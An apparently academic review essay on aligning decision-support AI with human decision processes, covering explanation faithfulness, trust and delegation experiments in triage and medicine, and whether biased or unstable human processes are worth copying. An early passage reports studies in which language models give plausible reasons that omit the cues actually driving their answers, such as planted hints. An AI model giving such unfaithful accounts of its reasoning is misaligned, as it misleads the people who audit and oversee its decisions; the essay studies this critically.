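Language models also generate reasons for their choices, but these may not describe how the models decided, so they can't simply replace regression. If a model's stated reason for choosing a patient is that she has children, a hospital could compare that reason with its physician's, but her having children may not have affected the model's choice.

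The triage systems show two ways an explanation can fail to reflect how a decision was made. The prompt that Ravichandran and colleagues used for high moral desert instructs the model to present reasoning that fits the principle. An explanation that mentions moral merit is therefore partly a result of that instruction, and would be expected even if something else had driven the choice. In Hu and colleagues' system, a vote over ten samples determines the final decision, and the explanation is the text of one sample chosen at random from those that gave the winning answer. That text can't describe the vote because the model wrote it before the votes were counted.

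The written reasoning is still of some use. Hu and colleagues found that models generally performed better when they wrote their reasoning before choosing an answer, so the writing probably affects the decision. But other influences may also affect the decision and never appear in the text.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and others gave language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers likewise never mentioned the position of the stockings when explaining their choices.

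Newer models that reason at length before answering have the same weakness. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Because the researchers planted the hints, these results don't give a rate of unfaithful explanations in ordinary use. But they show that a hospital can't assume an influence is absent just because the model never mentions it.

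Weller and Barkett compared stated and estimated weights in the credit study. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, although the regression gave it little weight. Weller and Barkett interpret this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, which it may be, but a regression can detect a cue's influence only if the cue varies. If nearly every profile described the customer as a foreign worker, and the model marked all of those customers down, the regression would attribute most of the effect to the intercept, as a general reluctance to lend, even though the model's label was accurate. They could settle whether the label is accurate by changing only foreign-worker status in each profile and counting how often the rating changed.

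Reading a model's internal activity doesn't remove the problem. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows this with an extended lens model, in which one lens turns the text into an internal representation and a second turns that representation into an answer. Laubrock asked language models whether people or AI systems had written a set of German texts. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. In a pilot study, four commercial models each recognised at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages, although two of the models had written them.

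A model can therefore hold the relevant information and fail to use it. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant made this failure worse on average for judgments of authorship, but it corrected several raw models' wrong answers about whether negated statements are true. Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments about news texts to a model's training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook material but became inverted on chat messages. A hospital that trains a model on one kind of decision could similarly make it worse at another.

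Laubrock's study concerns answers, not written explanations, but it limits what an engineer can conclude from finding "number of dependents" inside a network. To trace what affected the answers, Laubrock replaced internal states in one version of a model with states from another and checked whether the answer changed. This method requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give customers.

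A hospital without that access can still test an explanation by changing the facts it cites. If the model writes that it chose a patient because she has two children, the hospital can resubmit the case with one child, then with none, changing nothing else. A single unchanged answer proves little, since the model might still choose her for other reasons, so the test should focus on pairs of closely matched patients. A language model can answer thousands of these pairs, far more than the physician it is supposed to resemble.

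## Experiments on whether similarity to the user raises trust, delegation and performance

A language model with the right decision weights doesn't help a hospital if the physicians there refuse to rely on it. Keswani and colleagues argue that people are more willing to trust and delegate to a system that reasons as they do. To test this, researchers must make some systems more like their users than others and compare how the users respond.

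A system can be like its user by making the same choices, having the same priorities (such as saving the most lives), or going through the same steps to reach a choice. Physicians who follow Rules A and C, for example, choose the same patient from every pair, but only those who follow Rule A add up points. Most of the relevant experiments have varied choices or priorities, and their results may not hold for steps.

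### Sharing a medic's priorities

Much of this work comes from In the Moment, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). It supports systems that could handle combat triage without human oversight and investigates whether people are more willing to delegate to a system aligned with them as individuals. Triage suits this question because experienced medics often disagree about whom to treat first.

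*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (Summerville, de Visser and colleagues, 2025) studied people recruited online and experts in military triage. According to Keswani and colleagues, both groups were more likely to trust an AI and delegate to it if they thought it made medical decisions the way they would. Keswani and colleagues also cite this paper and *Trust in Aligned AI Decision Makers* (McVay and others, 2025) for the finding that people delegate more to AIs that rank ethical considerations as they do. The two papers share authors, including McVay, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

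Perceived similarity is hard to interpret because someone who already trusts a system may assume that it thinks like her. Giving people partners that actually differ is more informative. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Lee paired participants with a human or an automated partner whose goals either matched theirs or didn't. Each participant solved a simplified triage task, then either kept their own solution or accepted the partner's. No one delegated to a partner with different goals. When partners had similar goals, participants delegated more often to humans than to automated partners.

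That effect is very strong, but it concerns goals. A partner with different goals will often recommend the wrong patient by the participant's standards, even if its reasoning is familiar.

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity more finely. It studied two priorities: saving as many lives as possible, and favouring patients likely to function well afterwards. A medic with the first priority might treat several moderately injured people before one severely injured person.

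Each participant answered a series of triage questions, and the researchers summarised the answers as a distribution, which records how often the person makes each kind of choice. They compared it with the AI's distribution using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

Here P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If a medic favours the larger group in 80% of cases and an AI does so in 50%, the divergence is about 0.07. If both do so in half of the cases, the divergence is 0, even if they never do so in the same case. A low divergence therefore means that the two have similar tendencies overall, but they may not treat the same patients.

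Participants saw the decisions of an anonymous decision-maker, without any explanation and without knowing that it was an AI. They then rated how much they trusted it and said whether they would let it make similar decisions. Hiding that it was an AI kept participants' opinions about AI out of the ratings, but without an explanation they could only guess how it reasoned.

In a study of 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, similarity didn't significantly predict trust for either priority, saving lives or quality of life. Cohn and colleagues thought about 12 questions per priority were too few to measure it well, and that the scenarios were unclear. In the next study, they shortened the scenarios, added a severity score for each injury, and changed how they estimated the distributions. Similarity now predicted trust and delegation for saving lives,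 but not for quality of life. When they rescored people's priorities in the same data with a method they devised afterwards, similarity predicted trust and delegation for both.

The result for saving lives is encouraging, but so much changed between the two studies that it is hard to tell which change mattered. The result for quality of life is much weaker. The new scoring method needs to be tested on new participants, because researchers who revise a measure after it fails may fit it to chance features of one sample.

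### Choosing the same patient

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study for the same programme that varied choices directly. The researchers recruited 263 people without medical training, 218 through Reddit and 45 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants made choices in four triage scenarios. They then saw an artificial decision-maker make either the same choice or the opposite one in similar scenarios, with details such as the injury changed. They rated their trust in it on a five-point scale.

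One group could click a button to see an explanation of the choice, a second saw the explanation automatically, and a third got none. In the group with the button, agreement with the AI multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87 (p = 0.02). A participant with a 50% chance of giving one of the top two ratings to an AI that disagreed with her would have a 65% chance of giving one to an AI that agreed.

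Many other things also affected trust. Across all three groups, the correlation between agreement and trust was 0.15 in the larger sample, from Reddit, and 0.22 in the smaller one. Agreement therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in trust ratings in the first sample and 5% in the second. Part of this small effect may come from the questionnaire, which also covered whether the decision-maker shared the participant's approach to decisions. Participants who had just seen an AI make the same choices they did would naturally say that it shared their approach.

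In Smith and colleagues' study, showing an explanation multiplied the odds of higher trust by about 1.5 when the AI disagreed with the participant and 1.1 when it agreed, compared with showing no explanation. These estimates contradict their conclusion that explanations helped most when the AI had already agreed. None of the differences involving explanations was statistically significant, so the study doesn't settle whether explanations help more when the AI agrees or disagrees.

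The explanation groups varied whether participants saw reasons, but not whose reasons they saw. The finding that people trust an AI somewhat more when it makes the same choice as they do is therefore evidence about outcome alignment. In triage, participants get no feedback about who survived, so agreement may be their only sign of the AI's competence.

### Explanations that overlap with the user's own

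A 2024 study of melanoma diagnosis by Tirtha Chanda and others, with more than 100 dermatologists, came closer to testing similarity in the steps of a decision. Their AI supported each diagnosis by pointing out visible features of the mole that dermatologists also look for. Dermatologists trusted the AI more when it explained its diagnoses than when it only stated them, although the explanations did not make their own diagnoses significantly more accurate. A dermatologist's trust also rose with the overlap between the AI's explanations and their own, a result that Keswani and colleagues highlight.

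However, the overlap was not randomly assigned. Dermatologists who cite the same features as the AI probably also reach the same diagnosis more often, and agreement alone could raise their trust. The researchers could check this by looking only at moles on which the dermatologist and the AI agreed. If trust still rose with overlap, that would be good evidence that shared reasons raise trust apart from agreement on the diagnosis, but it would not show that people care how an AI combines those features.

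A 2025 study by Elizabeth Phillips and Bertram Malle also suggests that reasons matter. According to Keswani and colleagues, it found that people were more willing to forgive an AI's errors if they believed it had followed ethically sound and well-intentioned principles. The study's title says that justifications can repair trust "even under moral disagreement". But a person can consider a principle sound without using it herself. For example, a physician who takes patients' dependents into account might forgive an AI that ignores dependents in order to treat everyone equally.

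### How much difference users tolerate

No decision model will match a physician exactly, so a hospital needs to know how close the match must be. The best evidence is still the study by Borders and others, in which medics accepted colleagues with a different tolerance for risk but often rejected those who favoured their own group. Keswani and colleagues call risk tolerance a soft constraint, which allows some variation, and group favouritism a hard constraint, which allows none. They suspect that users would also accept an AI that ranked the users' main considerations in a slightly different order.

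If this is right, a single similarity score is a poor guide to what users will accept. The earlier model that overvalued dependents had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the hospital's decision weights. Suppose a physician shares the hospital's weights and gives ethnicity no weight. A model that copies her other weights but gives ethnicity a weight of 0.6 has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with her weights. She would probably refuse to use it, even though its score is much higher than the earlier model's.

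An experiment could raise an AI's tolerance for risk a little at a time until medics stop delegating to it, which would show how much difference they accept in a machine. Researchers would have to repeat this for each consideration, since how much difference a medic accepts on one is a poor guide to how much she accepts on another.

### Advice from a machine with similar errors

A physician who wants a second opinion needs one that sometimes differs from her own. If she and an AI each misread 10 of 100 X-rays and their errors are unrelated, the AI will correctly read about 9 of the 10 she misread, and its disagreement will give her a reason to look again. If the AI makes the same errors she does, it will confirm all 10 of her misreadings.

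*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Nina Grgić-Hlača, Claude Castelluccia and Krishna Gummadi, 2022) reports experiments with 901 participants that varied how closely a machine's errors resembled human ones. Participants considered the more similar machines more useful, accurate and predictable. They were also more likely to take a similar machine's advice when it contradicted their own judgment.

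But the less similar machines gave advice that differed from people's own choices more often, so they had more influence overall. For example, if a similar machine's advice differs from the user's choice in 10 of 100 cases and the user switches to the machine's answer in 40% of them, four decisions change. If a less similar machine's advice differs in 30 cases and the user switches in only 25% of them, seven or eight decisions change. Whether those changes help depends on how often the machine is right.

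These experiments varied the pattern of errors but not the reasoning behind them. They support the idea that similarity makes advice more persuasive. They also show that as a machine becomes more like its user, the user trusts it more but has fewer chances to learn from it.

### The trade-off between agreeing and helping

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, put this trade-off into a mathematical model. They assume that people ignore advice when they are confident in their own judgment. When unsure, people follow the AI with a probability that depends on how often it has agreed with them in cases where they were confident:

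r = 1 − d

Here r is the probability of following the AI and d is its rate of disagreement in the confident cases. Suppose a radiologist is right about 90% of the X-rays she feels confident about. An AI that never made a mistake would disagree with her on 10% of them, so she would follow it on only 90% of the X-rays she was unsure about. If a less accurate AI repeated her errors in the confident cases, she would follow it on all the X-rays she was unsure about.

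The flawless AI would still be far more useful. The trade-off becomes serious with imperfect systems. Suppose she gets half of the X-rays she is unsure about right. One AI agrees with her on 60% of the cases she is confident about and gets 80% of the unsure ones right. Another agrees on 90% and gets 70% right. In the model, she gets 68% of the unsure cases right with either AI, because her lower trust in the first cancels out its higher accuracy.

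Amin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no single system can be the best possible at both agreeing with people and helping them. They therefore train two systems: an aligned AI that imitates people in cases where people are confident, and a complementary AI that learns the correct answers in cases where people are not. An adaptive system then shows the user the advice from whichever AI is more confident.

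They tested these systems on a set of photographs of five everyday objects, such as parachutes, and five breeds of dog. People identify the objects easily but confuse the dogs. Amin and colleagues simulated the users from 4,644 human judgments of 500 of the photographs. The simulated person, working alone, was right 65.1% of the time:

| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the person with the AI |
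|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Adaptive | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The aligned AI lowered its users' accuracy. An exact copy of the user would have left accuracy at 65.1%, because it would only have repeated the user's own answers. The aligned AI did worse than that because it had learned mainly from photographs that people found easy. It was little help with photographs of dogs, but users followed its answers on them because it had agreed with them about photographs of parachutes. A physician could likewise follow an AI on rare cases, where it fails, because it matches her on routine ones.

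The simulation assumes that people rely more on an AI that agrees with them, so its results can't be evidence that they do. For that evidence, Amin and colleagues rely on earlier experiments, including a 2021 study by Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin. Amin and colleagues also stopped training the AIs early, at about human accuracy, so that the human could still contribute. The figures therefore don't predict how well a team would do with the best available system.

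In the last row of the table, the adaptive AI was right more often alone than with its user, who sometimes wrongly overruled it. This is a different problem for anyone who wants a human to make the final decision, because a hospital that cared only about accuracy would let the AI decide.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 studies of people working with AI. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decision tasks. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and lose when the AI was better, probably because a person has to know when to defer.

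Keswani and colleagues cite this analysis in contrast to 2020 work by Bryan Wilder, Eric Horvitz and Ece Kamar, who trained AI systems to complement people and improved their combined performance. The two results are compatible, since an average over 106 studies can hide some good designs. But the analysis didn't sort AIs by how closely they resembled their users, so it doesn't directly support similarity either.

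### When confidence is aligned

A 2025 study by Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez seems to favour alignment, but they use the word in another sense. They had 703 people predict the outcome of a card game and state their confidence before and after seeing the AI's confidence. They call the person and the AI aligned if a positive outcome never becomes less likely when both are more confident of it. Suppose patients benefit from a treatment 60% of the time when a doctor and an AI are both fairly confident that they will, but 70% of the time when both are doubtful. Their confidence would be misaligned, and a doctor who sensibly favoured treatment when confidence was higher would favour the patients less likely to benefit.

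The researchers varied alignment mostly by changing which cards each group saw while keeping the AI the same. For a fourth group, they adjusted the AI's confidence to improve alignment. People tended to make better decisions when alignment was higher.

This improves performance as well as trust, but it doesn't require similar reasoning. In three of the four groups, the AI's confidence was statistically independent of the player's. An AI could be perfectly aligned in this sense while using information and methods that no player would recognise.

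A follow-up, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026), examines how quickly someone could learn when to follow the AI. Four levels of human confidence and 13 of AI confidence give 52 combinations. Under perfect alignment, the learner needs only one cutoff for each level of her confidence, or four in total. Without alignment, the expected loss from learning over T decisions can grow as fast as √(|H|·|B|·T), where |H| and |B| are the numbers of human and AI levels. With perfect alignment, an algorithm can keep the loss to about √(|H|·T·log T), which doesn't depend on |B|.

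Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran learning algorithms on the records of the four card-game groups and of 471 people who had done four other tasks. In seven of the eight cases, algorithms that exploited alignment lost less than one that didn't, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was guessing people's incomes from census data. Whether human users would learn as efficiently remains to be tested.

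### Is measured performance enough?

Korteling and colleagues hold that trust in AI should rest mainly on objective performance. On this view, users in the similarity experiments trust a machine that agrees with them because they mistake agreement for competence, and a hospital should correct this weakness by showing its users how well the machine has performed.

In 2024, Daehwan Ahn and others ran experiments with 1,511 people who made predictions with an AI's help. Showing people how the AI's predictions had turned out reliably increased their trust in it, but making the AI interpretable didn't. Neither improved people's own predictions much.

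Patients also seem to care about performance. EndoAI (2026) describes an experiment published in *JAMA Network Open* in which people compared imaginary medical visits where an AI helped diagnose a rash. The visits differed in features such as the AI's performance and whether a clinician was present, and the experiment produced 36,000 observations. *Patient trust in medical AI*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that trust rose most when the AI performed above specialist level. Performance was the most common reason people gave for their choices, although only 25.7% mentioned it. The reported results compare performance with safeguards such as a clinician's presence, so they don't show how patients would weigh performance against familiar reasoning.

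Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is one of the most important grounds for trust, but reply that in some important settings people still want a system that reasons as they do, or would benefit from one, particularly if it also corrected their mistakes. This establishes that people want such systems, but not that their preference is wise. If reliable follow-up data confirm that an AI reads X-rays better than a radiologist, her preference for familiar reasoning is a weak reason to reject the AI.

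The reply is stronger for kidney allocation, where there is no record of which choices were right or wrong. If a hospital instead shows a physician how often the AI agreed with her past choices, that measures similarity, so Korteling and colleagues' advice no longer distinguishes between the two views. Even then, agreement on past cases may be all she needs. The case for also matching the steps in her reasoning depends on whether doing so helps her predict the AI's choices in new cases or matters to her for its own sake.

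### Trust as a target

More trust is useful only if it matches how good the system is, a match researchers call calibration. A physician who follows a bad AI more often will make worse decisions, as the aligned AI's users did. Stated trust can also be a poor guide to behaviour, because people who say they trust a system less after it deteriorates don't always rely on it less.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) accepts that calibrated trust matters for opaque and error-prone systems, but warns that judging clinical AI by trust and reliance can be a trap. Benk and Sokol (2026) take the criticism further in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in a foggy trail as a storm approaches. An AI correctly says that the left path is shorter. He takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures his head.

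The hiker's trust was well calibrated, since the AI was right about the distance. But he might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience. Benk and Sokol distinguish between choosing an option, choosing a strategy for deciding, and choosing which goals and options to consider. Following an AI is only one strategy, and measuring how well people follow it does not address the choice of strategy or the choice of goals and options.

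They accept calibration as a goal for well-defined problems, where someone can list the possible outcomes and check the answer, but object to using it where goals are unclear or the right answer is unknowable. Kidney allocation is partly a problem of the second kind. A researcher can't tell whether a physician trusts an AI too much if nobody knows how often it is right. Using the AI may also change the physician's priorities, and therefore the standard by which she judges it.

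The same criticism applies to some research on process alignment. An AI that compares two patients just as the physician does still relies on the assumptions that these are the options and that the form lists the relevant facts. Benk and Sokol would want it to help the physician question both. They acknowledge, as a difficulty for their proposal, that people find it hard to call a decision good after it has ended in a head injury, however sensible the process was.

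Experiments on trust are still useful despite their argument, because a hospital has to know whether physicians will use a system. But the physicians' willingness to use it doesn't prove that the system is good.

### An experiment that varies only the steps

To isolate the effect of the steps, researchers would have to hold fixed the choices, the accuracy, and the length, clarity and truthfulness of the explanations. Rules A and C make this possible because two AIs built on them would have the same accuracy on any test that used the hospital's current form.

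Researchers could teach half of the participants to use Rule A and half to use Rule C, then randomly assign each person an AI that follows one of the rules. If one rule's explanation were simply more appealing, it would appeal to both groups, so comparing matched and mismatched pairs would largely cancel out its advantage. The wording of Keswani and colleagues' survey could not do this. Participants trained in a laboratory might care less about a rule than a physician who has used it for years, so a second version should use an information board to identify and recruit people who already favour one of the rules.

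Experiments should measure whether people delegate when something is at stake. For example, participants could pay a small fee to swap their AI for the other one, which would measure how much they value similarity as well as whether they prefer it. If 50% of people delegate to a mismatched AI and 60% to a matched one, researchers would need about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

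The experiment could also test whether similarity helps users check an AI. After participants had practiced, the researchers would add the "very high gain" category, on which the two rules disagree, and ask participants to predict their AI's choices. If people with a matched AI predicted its choices better, similarity would have a practical benefit beyond making them comfortable. If they just assumed the AI would keep choosing as they did, and missed faults the researchers had planted, their comfort with it would be dangerous.

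A laboratory result would still need confirmation in hospitals, because no patient's treatment depended on the AI in the triage pilot, the card game or the simulation with photographs. Research on clinical tools in general gives little reason to expect that laboratory gains will carry over. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that such tools sometimes improve clinicians' decisions and sometimes don't, and that the reasons are often unclear.

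Smith and colleagues call for field experiments in military exercises and emergency drills, and for studies that follow users over time, including after the AI makes a mistake. A hospital that already uses an AI could also give some physicians a version that follows their own steps and others a version that makes the same recommendations by different steps. It could then record how often each group overrules the AI and whether reviewers agree with those decisions.

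## Which human process an AI should follow

A hospital could run a field trial to measure whether physicians rely more on an AI that follows their own steps, but whether those steps deserve copying is an ethical question. People test an ethical argument by working out what it would require in particular cases and asking whether they can accept the result. The argument for copying a physician's process also depends on a factual assumption, that she has a process to copy.

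"Process" can mean how a person really decides (her actual process), how she says she decides (her reported process), or how she would, on reflection, approve of deciding (her endorsed process). Supporters of process alignment don't all have the same one in mind. Cousins and colleagues aim at "faithfully representing humans' actual decision-making processes". Keswani and colleagues argue in their position paper for an AI that reasons as its users would with enough time and information. A physician may decide quite differently at the end of a night shift than when she is calm and rested.

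### The hiring manager

Keswani and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity, but whose choices strongly favour graduates of elite universities. Suppose each candidate submits a work sample, which she marks out of 10. An engineer fits a model to her past choices and finds that she in effect adds 4 points for an elite degree, but she says she adds 4 points for a degree from a university not yet represented on her team.

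When the engineer shows her the conflict, she concludes that she was using elite degrees as a sign of ability, which the work sample already measures. She decides to go by the sample and let varied schooling break ties. Three candidates then apply:

| Candidate | Work sample | Actual process | Reported process | Endorsed process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, elite university already on the team | 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
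| Ben, university new to the team | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Cleo, state university already on the team | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

An AI would hire Ana if it followed the process she actually uses, Ben if it followed the process she reports using, and Cleo if it followed the process she endorses.

She might instead have concluded that elite graduates do perform better at her firm and kept the 4 points, in which case her endorsed process would be her actual one. Nobody can calculate her endorsed process from her choices and statements, because it depends on what she concludes when she reflects.

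A model of the process she endorses would also lose points on predictive accuracy, the usual measure. If an elite degree tipped 30 of her last 100 decisions, the model would get those 30 wrong and score at most 70%, even though it does what she now wants. To test it fairly, the engineer would need new judgments that she made slowly and with the conflict in mind.

Keswani and colleagues favor the process people endorse, arguing that users will trust a system only if it reflects reasoning "they endorse, not just patterns they exhibit". They suggest that the system show users where the two conflict, ask why, and let users choose whether to change the model or their own decision. They concede that there is little evidence on how best to do this. A manager who has just learned that her choices look biased may say whatever sounds respectable, which would give the engineer another account of her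 reasoning rather than a process she endorses. Asking her to apply the new rule to real candidates a month later would better test whether she endorses it.

### Answers that change from day to day

A process is easier to copy if it stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's choices about who should receive a kidney stayed the same over time. Participants saw the same six pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Three pairs were meant to be easy and three to divide people. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features so that participants would be less likely to recognise the repeats. They analysed the 19 people in one study and 52 in another who had answered at least 300 questions. Cousins and colleagues later drew on these studies.

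Stability here is the share of a pair's showings on which a participant made her more frequent choice, so it can't fall below 50%. In the larger study, average stability was at least 99% for the easy pairs but only 86% to 88% for the hard ones, and 47 of the 52 participants changed their answer to a repeated pair at least once. In the smaller study, stability was between 90% and 95% for the pairs meant to be hard.

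A stability of 86% means that someone who usually chooses patient A does so 86% of the time. She will give the same answer on two separate occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), and a one-time survey has a 14% chance of recording the choice she usually rejects.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changed answers. In the larger study, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers and 9.1 for their usual one. They also changed their answers more often when a fitted model gave the two patients similar scores. A person with a fixed process could do the same. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a physician whose weights never change will pick the lower-scoring patient 14% of the time if the utility gap is 1.8. Changed answers alone therefore don't show that a person's process has changed.

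Boerstler and colleagues looked for changes in process by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The predictions matched on about 80% of pairs when the models came from the same person's sessions, and on about 74% when they came from different people's. For a simulated person who applied one rule without error, they matched on about 88%. The researchers took the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions.

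That comparison is too harsh on real people. Someone with fixed weights still gives noisy answers, so the models fitted to those answers differ. The small gap between how well a person's models agree with each other and how well they agree with strangers' models is also misleading. The researchers fitted each same-person model to a single session of about 60 answers, but used all of each person's sessions when comparing different people. A simulated person with fixed weights and realistic noise would be a fairer standard.

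Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions, using eight features per patient. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12).

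The 196 participants with the steadier answers relied increasingly on the feature they cared about most. Another 55 gave unsteady answers but kept using much the same broad set of features. The remaining 153 also gave unsteady answers, and their fitted weights shifted a lot. Part of that shift comes from the measure, which adds up the changes between sessions and so can only grow. The prediction errors are better evidence. In three of four comparisons for this group, the error rate of a model trained on one session rose as more questions passed. Constant noise would have produced a constant error rate, so something had changed, although it may have been their attention and not their values.

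People may rely more on one feature over time because they are tired and want to save effort, or because making choices has helped them work out what they care about. Suppose the physician starts by weighing dependents, drinking and life years, and ends by considering only life years. The hospital should copy her first session if she was tired, but her last if she had settled her view. Averaging the two would give it a rule she never held. Engineers can give recent choices more weight or discount noise, but to pick the right method they must know why the choices changed. Keswani and colleagues conclude that engineers can't learn this from choices alone, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

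Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. Ratings from people with steady answers differed most from the fitted weights, because these people relied on few features but reported that more mattered. The difference between groups was only borderline significant. The mismatch could reflect poor self-knowledge, or these participants may have reported the features they thought should count.

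Both studies asked laypeople about hypothetical patients over a period of days. A physician's process might be steadier, or it might change more over a career. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why long-term change is harder to handle. If the physician learns something new about dialysis, an AI can reasonably follow her better-informed preference. But people's values also drift, adapt to bad circumstances, or change because people decide to live differently. After such a change, the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. Asking the physician to reflect can't settle which one the AI should follow, because she would endorse one process before the change and another after it.

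### Consistent but not corrected

Cousins and colleagues use axioms that exclude order effects and circular preferences, though they acknowledge that people show both. They say the axioms describe the process a person would prefer to follow if nothing constrained her. They ask whether a model that excludes such deviations aligns an AI with the process people use or with an idealised version of it, and they see virtues in both.

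This is hard to square with their aim of representing actual processes. If the physician picks the patient on the left in 60% of evenly matched pairs, their model will put the figure at 50%. It misdescribes her, although she would surely agree that position shouldn't matter. (In the stability studies, where the researchers shuffled the positions, a habit like this would look like an unstable preference.)

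The ban on circular preferences is easier to dispute. Someone who picks whichever option is ahead on more features, as the simulated DM5 does, can end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Once she notices, she may abandon the rule, or she may think that being ahead on more features is a good enough reason for each choice, even though the three choices form a circle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rationality doesn't require all of a person's preferences to fit one consistent scale. An engineer could ask each user whether she stands by her circular preferences instead of adopting an axiom that rules them out for everyone.

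The idealisation also removes only inconsistencies. If a physician marks down every patient of one ethnic group by the same amount, her prejudice does not depend on the order in which patients are presented or make her preferences circular. A model fitted to her choices would therefore keep the prejudice while removing her habit of favouring the patient shown on the left. The resulting process is not the one she actually uses, and she may not endorse it either.

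### Copying bias and fatigue

Critics can object that many human processes shouldn't be copied. An AI that copied a tired radiologist, or the clinicians who missed physical causes of knee pain in Black patients, would repeat their mistakes in every hospital that used it.

Weller and Barkett quantified this worry in an audit of German credit data. In the weights they estimated, marital status and sex had a share of 0.16 and foreign-worker status 0.13, close to legitimate cues such as housing (0.16) and length of employment (0.17). A bank whose AI matched those weights would count a customer's sex and marital status about as heavily as her housing. The five language models initially gave marital status and sex an average share of 0.08 and foreign-worker status 0.11. Their reliance on marital status and sex stayed about the same when the prompt gave them the estimated weights. Matching the weights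 more closely would have improved a model's process alignment score but led it to treat customers worse.

The data record who repaid, so these weights can't show that the bank's officers were prejudiced. The weights do support another part of the objection, which is that even an accurate summary of past cases can include patterns a bank has no right to act on. The argument against copying people therefore doesn't depend on proving that they were irrational.

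The usual reply is that nobody can correct a process they can't see. An excellent accuracy score would show only that the hiring manager's AI makes the same choices she does. Her fitted weights show the 4 points for an elite degree, and she can then ask whether the degree should earn them. Weller and Barkett call this use of the weights an audit. Keswani and colleagues would let users flag reasoning that the system should avoid, including habits that appear only under stress or fatigue, and have the system show how it avoids that reasoning.

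This reply is right, but it mainly supports interpretability. To see the elite bonus inside an AI, the manager needs a model she can read, whether or not it reasons as she does. Resemblance matters when she wants to find out what is wrong with her own decisions, because she then needs an accurate description of how she makes them. The firm should use that description to diagnose the problems and run a different model, built on the process she endorses.

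An engineer who sees a bias still has to remove it, and deleting a variable may not be enough. Suppose graduates of elite universities are also the most likely to have had unpaid internships. If the engineer deletes the university column and refits the model to the same choices, much of the lost weight will move to internships, and the AI will go on favouring many of the same people. The engineer has to correct the choices or set the weight on internships by judgment, and someone has to want that correction. Weller and Barkett acknowledge that an organisation could use their method to make an AI follow its discriminatory policies.

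### What "thinks like me" refers to

An AI can resemble its user in the features it considers, the rules it applies to them, or the values it serves, and it can match in one of these respects without matching in the others. The physicians who follow Rules A and C look at the same features but apply different rules. Two people might use the same features and rules but hold different values, as when both subtract a point for heavy drinking, one because it threatens the transplant and the other because she blames the patient. An AI that predicted survival from 200 blood measurements could serve a physician's aim of saving as many years of life as possible while using features she has never looked at.

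Keswani and colleagues reject the view that neural networks already think like people because neurons inspired their design. They cite research finding that even the best networks work at different levels of abstraction from human reasoning. Resembling the brain also wouldn't settle which person's process an AI should follow, since two physicians have the same kind of brain and can still disagree about which patient should live.

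Keswani and colleagues suggest that an AI should follow people's conscious reasoning about features in a specific decision, since clinicians in interviews looked for agreement on the factors that mattered. They expect the right level to vary. For example, a radiologist may care about details of an image, while an internist cares about test results and the patient's situation.

Which process an AI should follow also depends on why the user wants it to decide as people do. A medic who will not delegate to anyone who favours his own group needs to know which features the AI uses, but may not care how it combines the others. A physician who wants to predict the AI's choice between the next two patients needs to know its rules. Values matter most when the situation changes, such as when the hospital's form starts to record whether a heavy drinker has completed treatment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues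 argue that preferences people express in one context are unlikely to carry over to another, and that an AI that helps someone across many contexts has to learn the values she builds her preferences from.

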